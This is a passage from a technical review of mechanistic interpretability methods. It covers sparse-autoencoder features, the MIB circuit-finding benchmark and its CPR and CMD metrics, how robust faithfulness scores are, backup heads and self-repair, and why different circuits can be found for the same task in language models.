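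SAE features did no better on this test than the plain dimensions of the vector. The best results came from directions learned with supervision, using examples of how the variable should change the answer. This counts against assuming that an SAE will supply one clean node for each variable a researcher cares about. But the test covers one location in the model at a time and involves no edges, so it doesn't compare whole graphs. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the nodes, which is the main reason for training a dictionary.

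A feature can miss its variable through absorption, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with a Gemma 2 feature for words that begin with S. The feature does not activate on "short", where a feature specific to that word also carries the information about its first letter. Ablating the specific feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect larger than 0.5. Training encourages absorption because it penalizes two active features more than one. A graph for that prompt would have no active node for "begins with S", even though the model was using the letter.

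### The case for learned features

People find learned features easier to understand than neurons. This is now a better argument for using them than small circuits, since neuron circuits can be just as small. In Marks and colleagues' study, human raters judged SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features in the circuits more interpretable than random ones. The size of this advantage may depend on the kind of feature and neuron. Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each unit and then use the description to recognize new examples. Accuracy was 0.82 to 0.84 for adapter features and 0.80 for MLP neurons.

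Marks and colleagues also showed that readable features can be useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Shi and colleagues note that removing the same number of random features made no difference.

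Removing neurons instead reached only 41.5%, even though the researchers used balanced data to help choose them. However, they removed neurons by setting them to their averages and features by setting them to zero. A newer neuron graph, such as the circuits Arora and colleagues later developed, might do better.

Some evidence also suggests that the edges between learned features add information. Shi and colleagues describe a test from a May 2026 research update, in which a language model had to identify which of several similar-looking transcoder features would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its average ranking error was 0.457 when it saw only texts that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one connected to. The connections helped more than adding the tokens that each feature promotes, which gave an error of 0.446.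 However, the test covered only ten groups of features, and the remaining error is large.

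## How does the MIB benchmark compare ways of finding circuits?

Most papers that introduce a way of finding circuits use their own tasks, models and ablations to test it, so their results are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, standardizes these choices. Its circuit track tests every method on the same models and prompts and scores the resulting circuits in the same way.

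### Tasks, models and prompts

The track has four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences about people such as John and Mary.
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice: questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The prompt contains the answer, so the task tests whether the model can pick the right letter.
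- ARC: multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, in an easy set and a challenge set.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two tasks because researchers hadn't. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark uses a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. That leaves twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. Llama is the only model that qualifies for arithmetic or the challenge set.

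Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, so differences between methods can't come from the choice of second prompt.

Half of the test prompts are public. The other half are private, and researchers have to upload their circuits to get a score on them. For IOI, the private half uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. There are 1,000 private prompts for IOI but only 50 for multiple choice.

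### Measuring a circuit's size

A researcher can submit either nine circuits or importance scores for the model's components. The nine circuits must contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. If the researcher submits scores, the benchmark builds the nine circuits from the top-ranked components.

Some methods select edges and others select whole nodes, so the benchmark converts each circuit to a weighted edge count. Keeping a node counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges. If a method keeps only some entries of a node's output vector, each outgoing edge is weighted by the fraction kept. A head with 200 outgoing edges and a quarter of its entries in the circuit therefore adds 50 to the count.

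### CPR and CMD

For each circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt and computes

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual prompt. It is measured for the circuit C, the full model N and the empty circuit ∅, in which every component has its counterfactual activation. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −2 for the empty circuit, where the counterfactual answer has the higher logit. A circuit with an m of 2 has recovered 4 of the 5 points between −2 and 3, so its faithfulness is 0.8.

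Faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, it can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Whether this is good depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that people use "circuit" both for the part of a model that performs a task well and for the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, failures included. They therefore summarize each method with two numbers:

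- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Consider two families of circuits, measured only at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1 (the full model):

| Family | Faithfulness at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
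| A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

We can approximate an area by averaging the values at neighbouring sizes, multiplying each average by the gap between the sizes, and adding the results. For A's CPR, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95. For its CMD, the distances from 1 are 1, 0.4 and 0, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. A wins on CPR and loses on CMD because its half-size circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

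Both summaries give little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. Sizes up to 1% make up 1% of the area, and sizes above 20% make up 80% of it. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 edges, and the Greater-Than circuit that ACDC found has 68. So the circuits that someone might read barely affect a method's score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measure the area on a logarithmic scale of sizes, which rewards methods that recover the behaviour with small circuits.

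### How the baselines did

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's baseline results alongside newer entries. The table gives CMD for five of the pairs. Higher scores are better in the last column, which is for a model with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Llama, arithmetic | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, ARC challenge | Known circuit |
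|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The two versions of EAP-IG interpolate the token vectors and the activations in each layer, respectively.

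Random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 on every pair. A family of circuits with zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% would have a CMD of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because the next point on the curve is the full model, where faithfulness is 1 by definition. A random half of a model's edges evidently recovers very little of its behaviour.

EAP-IG on inputs had a CMD below 0.15 on every pair except Llama on the challenge set. It doesn't clearly beat plain EAP on CMD alone. Counting arithmetic once, it did better on four pairs, worse on three, and tied on four. Many CMD scores are so close to zero that there is little room to separate the better methods. The difference is much clearer on CPR, where EAP-IG did better on all eleven pairs, often by a wide margin (3.20 against 1.29 for Gemma on IOI).

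*Whole nodes.* Edge circuits generally beat node circuits. Attribution patching on whole nodes had a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven pairs, close to the 0.25 that a family of circuits would get with zero faithfulness at every size up to 50%. MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards a circuit's size, which helps explain this. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, with 12 going to MLPs, 396 to inputs of later heads and one to the logits. That is more than 1% of the model's edges, so a 1% node circuit can't include even one such head, while an edge circuit can include just the few connections that matter. One exception was multiple choice in Llama, where attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87 on nodes and 1.05 on edges.

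*Information flow routes* did better than random circuits in most but not all cases. They also select general-purpose components, and restoring a component that does the same thing on both prompts doesn't improve the score.

*Exact patching.* Measuring each edge's effect worked better than estimating it from gradients for GPT-2 on IOI, with a CPR of 2.30 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. For Qwen, exact patching scored lower than EAP-IG on both IOI (1.21 against 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16). One possible reason is that effects measured one edge at a time don't always predict what happens when the test removes most of the edges at once. EAP-IG takes some of its gradients at points where the whole input has moved towards the counterfactual, which may be closer to the test conditions, although the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. Exact patching also needed so much compute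 that its results cover only the two smallest models.

Mask learning, which trains with many edges removed together, also did well on the smaller models.

### The advantage of matching the test

In the table, EAP does much better on every pair when it scores edges with counterfactual activations than when it uses averages. But the benchmark also tests every circuit by inserting counterfactual activations, so scoring edges this way estimates what the test measures, while mean ablation estimates something else. Mean ablation might have done better than counterfactual patching if the test had used averages, so these results don't show that counterfactual patching is the better way to find a mechanism.

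The model with a known circuit provides an independent check. It comes from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers for testing interpretability methods. Of these, 85 implement circuits from Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, and one implements an IOI circuit. Tracr's weights differ greatly from those of a trained network, so a method that does well on them might fail on real models. *InterpBench* therefore contains transformers trained to implement the same circuits.

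Since the right edges are known for this model, Mueller and colleagues can judge a ranking without ablating anything. They measure how often an edge in the true circuit ranks above one outside it (the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Here the order of the two kinds of EAP reverses, with 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.73 for counterfactual activations. EAP-IG on inputs, the strongest baseline overall, scores lower than everything in the table except random. This is one artificial model, and gaps of a few hundredths may not mean much. Still, counterfactual patching leads only where the test uses the same patching.

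### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to compete on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and learns a mask over 1,000 training steps. A hybrid averages the scores from all four. They also tried adding information flow routes, but these were clearly weaker than EAP-IG, and they left them out of the final entries.

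Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how the program selects edges from them. The standard procedure is greedy. It starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed what it has already selected. They made three changes:

1. They computed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. For GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.
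2. They reserved part of the circuit for edges that help the right answer. With room for 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the program takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 largest remaining scores of either sign.
3. They replaced the greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the logits instead of single edges. The table shows results on the private test set for the pairs that all three teams attempted.

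| Method | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
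| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and left the average CMD at 0.03. Its circuits therefore favour the right answer more strongly than EAP-IG's do, but they don't resemble the full model more closely. This may be partly because Mondorf and colleagues tuned the Edge Pruning step to minimize CMD minus CPR. CPR varies over a far wider range than CMD, so it would have largely determined which settings they chose.

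Arad and colleagues conclude that the edge-selection entry has especially strong CMD scores. However, the EAP-IG baseline in their tables matches Mueller and colleagues' figures for the public test set, while the entries' scores are from the private set. Compared with the private-set baseline that Mondorf and colleagues report, the entry shows no visible difference on IOI and does slightly worse on multiple choice (a CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the baseline).

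Nikankin and colleagues, who developed the entry, also found only modest gains. On the public test set, their entry improved on the greedy procedure in four of six pairs for each metric. Most changes were small, such as a CMD of 0.0294 instead of 0.0308, though CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51 for Qwen on IOI. On the validation data, discarding unstable edges raised CPR on all six pairs but worsened CMD on four, including an increase from 0.03 to 0.28 for Qwen on IOI.

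Integer programming was much better than the greedy procedure at maximizing the total edge score, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak point is the scores, which don't reflect an edge's true importance closely enough.

Path scoring did well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen, where its CPR was not far above 0.25, the score of a circuit that recovers nothing.

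Small differences on multiple choice deserve little weight because each half of the test has only 50 questions. The parallel ensemble's CPR was 0.99 on the public half and 0.79 on the private half, a gap larger than most of the differences between methods. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, and they note that the task did not compare how much computation each method needs. The hybrid ensemble, for example, runs three attribution methods and then trains a mask, so it needs much more computation than EAP-IG.

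### The leaderboard since then

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, and Corti (2025), a healthcare AI company, announced in December 2025 that its method GIM (gradient interaction modifications) had reached first place. GIM changes how gradients pass through a model so that they account for components that compensate for each other. Ordinary gradients can miss this compensation in attention. If two positions hold the same name, lowering a head's attention score for one of them shifts attention to the other. The output stays the same, so the gradient is zero, even though the output depends on the head attending to at least one of the two. GIM corrects for this while keeping the speed of a gradient method.

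Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ranking for all circuit sizes, has since taken the lead. It is trained to maximize the logit difference, which also raises CPR. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that circuits from a single, untuned run of JuntaLearner had better CMD on the public test set than Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits. They also show that Matryoshka Attribution's circuits for GPT-2 on IOI overshoot the full model considerably. This is a practical example of the disagreement between families A and B, so anyone choosing a method from the leaderboard has to decide which metric suits their purpose.

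People don't necessarily use the method at the top of the leaderboard, either. In July 2026, Seth and colleagues still recommended EAP-IG as the default in their CircuitKIT toolkit.

Scores reported elsewhere can be hard to compare with those on the MIB leaderboard. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which introduces another circuit-tracing method, reports a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG with GPT-2 on IOI, compared with 1.85 in MIB's results. The paper's CMD for the same case is 0.03, so the two scores add up to 1, as they would for a single family of circuits whose faithfulness never exceeds 1. MIB's program ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute values for CMD, so a method's two scores there usually describe different circuits. *Circuit Fingerprints* may have used the same circuits for both. Even with the original code, Mondorf and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the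 baselines. Researchers testing a new method therefore need to run the baselines themselves, in the same way as they run the new method.

### Single prompts, readable nodes and larger models

MIB scores one circuit per task, averaged over many prompts. A method that produces a separate graph for each prompt, such as attribution graphs, has to merge them before MIB can score it, which removes the detail about individual prompts that the graphs are meant to provide. If a model solves different examples of a task in different ways, MIB gives a method no credit for distinguishing those ways.

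The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the nodes. A circuit of 300 edges between attention heads gets a perfect score if it reproduces the logit difference, even if nobody knows what the heads do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test only how well methods locate circuits. It introduces a benchmark for the next step, where a language model agent has to explain what the components do and how they work together. That benchmark builds on the *InterpBench* models, whose circuits are known in advance.

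The metric uses only two logits at one position, so a circuit could give its highest logit to a third word and still have a faithfulness of 1. Every MIB task has a short, fixed answer, so the benchmark provides no evidence about graphs for essays, conversations or long chains of reasoning.

The four pretrained models date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Results vary between models even within MIB. Path scoring, for example, does worse on Qwen than on GPT-2. The leaderboard is therefore a weak guide to which method would work best on a frontier model.

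## Does a high faithfulness score mean the right circuit was found?

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can produce a model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, but the intact model may produce that behaviour in a different way.

### How the details of the ablation change the score

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness score of 87% for their IOI circuit. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and kept each head in the circuit running only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the test with different settings. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score to a median well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did using activations from other prompts instead of averages.

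The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 1.75 / 2.5 = 70%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 150%, which average 100%. On the real IOI data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

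Which circuit is correct depends partly on the ablation. One of the tiny transformers that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The edge from its input to its attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. If the activation is replaced with zeros instead, the positions are lost, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues used zeros to define the correct circuit but activations from other prompts to search for it, which is why ACDC seemed to do poorly on this model. When the definition and the search used the same ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

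So two faithfulness scores can differ because they measure different things. Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros is the better choice for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to include the components that supply it.

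### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Fixing the ablation removes this ambiguity, but the score could still rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fourteen tasks. Four of them (IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and completing acronyms) use pretrained models. The other ten come from InterpBench, where the mechanism is known.

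They scored each circuit on faithfulness and on a second measure, Q. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, measured by KL divergence. Q was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, on the Greater-Than task, a valid year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness. Both circuits in a pair are the same size, so size can't explain a misranking.

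They first made circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for components outside it. Misrankings occurred on all fourteen tasks, although no search method had chosen these circuits. They then compared circuits that four discovery methods had found. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked under each ablation and, in brackets, the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from trusting a misranking.

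| Method | Other prompts' activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Mask learning | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

The rates in the first column are high, but the losses are small. Q comes from 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on IOI one percentage point is a difference of three answers in 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these rates, so sampling error could account for some of the misrankings. Large failures were rarer. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, three different faithfulness metrics all favoured a circuit whose Q was at least five points lower.

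Some misrankings may also be reasonable. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The first gives the wrong answer but is almost identical to the model, with a KL divergence of 0.0008, while the second gives the right answer with a divergence of 1.57. Q ranks the second circuit higher, but the first is arguably the better copy. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can rank circuits differently in this way.

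### Does ablation distort what the circuit receives?

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Components in a circuit read inputs from components outside it, and ablating those outside components changes the inputs. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a carries the information about the answer and b comes from outside the circuit and equals 1 on nearly every prompt. If ablation sets b to 0, the neuron outputs 0 even when a is 1. A rival circuit that relies on a less important neuron could then score higher because its neuron doesn't need b. Including b in the circuit would avoid this, but by the same reasoning the circuit would have to include every general-purpose component that supports it.

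To test this account, they selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and had a loss of at least half a point. They kept the circuits fixed and restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 cases, some restoration reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

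This is good evidence that the altered inputs affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they explain why it was wrong. The search could try up to 50 restorations per case, and a similar search might also reverse many correct rankings. Small restorations are more convincing, because restoring 80% of the groups brings both circuits close to the intact model, and the restored signals may contain information about the answer that the circuit would never have computed.

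Context distortion also affects Q, because Geng and colleagues measure Q by inserting activations from other prompts. A circuit with a higher Q performs better under one kind of altered input, but that doesn't make it closer to the model's mechanism. For example, the known circuits in InterpBench had a Q of 97% to 100%, but on average, circuits from EAP-IG scored as high on one of the ten tasks and higher on the other nine. This may be partly because the known circuits keep every outgoing edge of each component, including edges the computation doesn't need. Geng and colleagues say that their test concerns behaviour and doesn't identify the mechanism.

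### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating a component to see whether the model needs it has a different weakness, because other components may make up for the loss. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over the IOI task when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so her throw seems to make no difference even though it was the cause.

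The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with attention heads. They hold some later components, called witnesses, at their original values, and average over random sets of them because nobody knows in advance which components will compensate. Without witnesses, the backups outranked the name movers by 0.74 to 0.14. Adding witnesses reversed the order.

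The figure of 0.74 is surprising if the backups are dormant until the name movers fail, because patching a dormant head should do nothing. At least some of them must be contributing in normal runs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an account in which nothing has to switch on. They propose that a later component's contribution to the answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ,

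where λ is the strength of the main component's signal: 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. "Own" is what the later component contributes regardless of that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. With own = 0.3 and γ = −0.5, it contributes −0.2 in a normal run and 0.3 when the main signal is gone. Someone who only compares these two runs might think that a backup had woken up, when the component was responding to the signal all along.

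A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. On a task of judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the effects at two others fairly well. But those two lay between the fitted points, where many smooth curves would look similar. On IOI, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the account, and all seven were counterweights.

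Under either account, ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find the ones that compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead compares each head before and after removing the three main name movers. This ranked the eight known backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating single heads. But the method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

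### JuntaLearner and measures of necessity

JuntaLearner, the search method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, doesn't need to know the main heads. It ablates groups of heads together, so that a head and its backup can fail at the same time:

1. Give every head a score, starting at zero.
2. Draw random groups of k heads, favouring those with high scores.
3. Patch each group with activations from the counterfactual prompt and measure how far the logit difference falls. Optionally, hold some later heads at their original values.
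4. Adjust the scores to make groups with large effects more likely.
5. Reduce k in stages, for example from 20 heads to 1 in GPT-2 small, to separate the important heads from those that happened to share a group with them.

The final ranking comes from the adjustments recorded over the whole run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also introduce two measures for judging any circuit. The first, kill, measures necessity by patching the circuit itself instead of everything outside it:

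kill = (m(intact) − m(circuit patched)) / (m(intact) − m(all heads patched)),

where m is the average logit difference. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with the circuit patched and −1 with all heads patched, kill is 4/5 = 0.8.

A circuit could get a high kill score just by containing heads that the model needs for everything. The second measure, net, therefore takes the kill score, capped at 1, and subtracts the same circuit's average kill score on the other tasks, counting negative scores as zero. If the circuit above scores 0.3 and −0.1 on two other tasks, its net score is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

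The next table shows average results for circuits of attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The averages give more weight to small circuits, and higher is better. All methods except Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner rank heads by their signed effects.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
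| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the tuned version's settings using the same scores that the table reports, which gives it an advantage. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time, which ignores interactions between heads. Its clearer benefit is speed on large models. On Llama, the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes with JuntaLearner and 97 minutes with one-at-a-time patching, but JuntaLearner was slower on the two smaller models.

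Witnesses don't explain its results either. The default settings use none, and holding all eligible heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen, it improved the net score but reduced the kill and faithfulness scores. Training on groups of decreasing size, however, improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads.

The net scores reveal a problem that faithfulness scores can't. On Qwen, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative for three, meaning that removing its top-ranked heads damaged other tasks more, on average, than the one they were supposed to explain. This happened because those heads tended to be the same from task to task. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest worst-task faithfulness, at 0.42 compared with 0.32 for JuntaLearner's default. Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner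 each do well on the test that resembles their training, since the former is trained by patching what lies outside the circuit and the latter by patching the circuit itself.

### Different circuits for the same task

If several circuits can score well, it matters how much they differ. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can change it substantially. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits, repeating the search within one range of word frequency changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another range. Circuits from the same range shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and circuits from different ranges shared 36.6%.

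To test whether the differences mattered, they took the edges common to all conditions and added those found for only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other frequency ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The small advantage on their own range disappeared when they ablated with zeros, but the larger models then performed near chance, so there was little left to measure. In the full models above 70 million parameters, they also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in a different frequency range. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that edges transferred well.

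This kind of comparison is only useful if it can detect a real difference. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant recalling a memorized pair. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule worked equally well on each other's data, whereas edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule's data. Real models may not separate their mechanisms as neatly, but this result makes it less likely that the test missed a difference in the copying circuits.

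They also found that a poor circuit can score well on a lenient test. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the input and got a less reassuring result. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges, and their behaviour agreed at a rate barely above chance (kappa = 0.015). The most common type of circuit placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

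However, these circuits may not be equally good. About a third had only 10 edges, compared with 1,041 in Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit. Just over half came from one metric, under which only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed. Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and confirmed that their circuits performed the task. The two studies are compatible because circuits that pass a strict test may be interchangeable even though the full range of published settings also produces many that aren't.

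### Alternative accounts or mistakes?

One explanation for this variation is that a model may have more than one correct circuit. In the OR example, where either a or b is enough, a circuit with just one of them reproduces the output perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found several circuits with zero error for the same behaviour, as well as several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative neuron circuits in real models, which were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

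This reply justifies calling either circuit sufficient, but neither is a complete account, because the model in the example uses both inputs. A circuit containing only *a* wrongly implies that removing *a* would destroy the output.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two circuits might differ: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs can do the same job, or the model has independent routes to the answer. Repeated searches on similar data show how much variation to expect from instability alone. If the circuits differ more than that, researchers can check whether they are interchangeable by testing each on the other's prompts with only its own edges kept. A circuit that fails may be a mistake or may describe a different mechanism. A separate ablation, like the one for the two-rule transformers, can help decide which.

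Showing that routes are independent requires removing the circuits from the full model, first one at a time and then together. If the routes are independent, the model should still perform the task without either circuit, but not without both. Makou and colleagues didn't run this joint test, but removing a single copying circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the rest. This counts against a complete second route outside the circuit, though alternative routes that share some of its essential edges remain possible.
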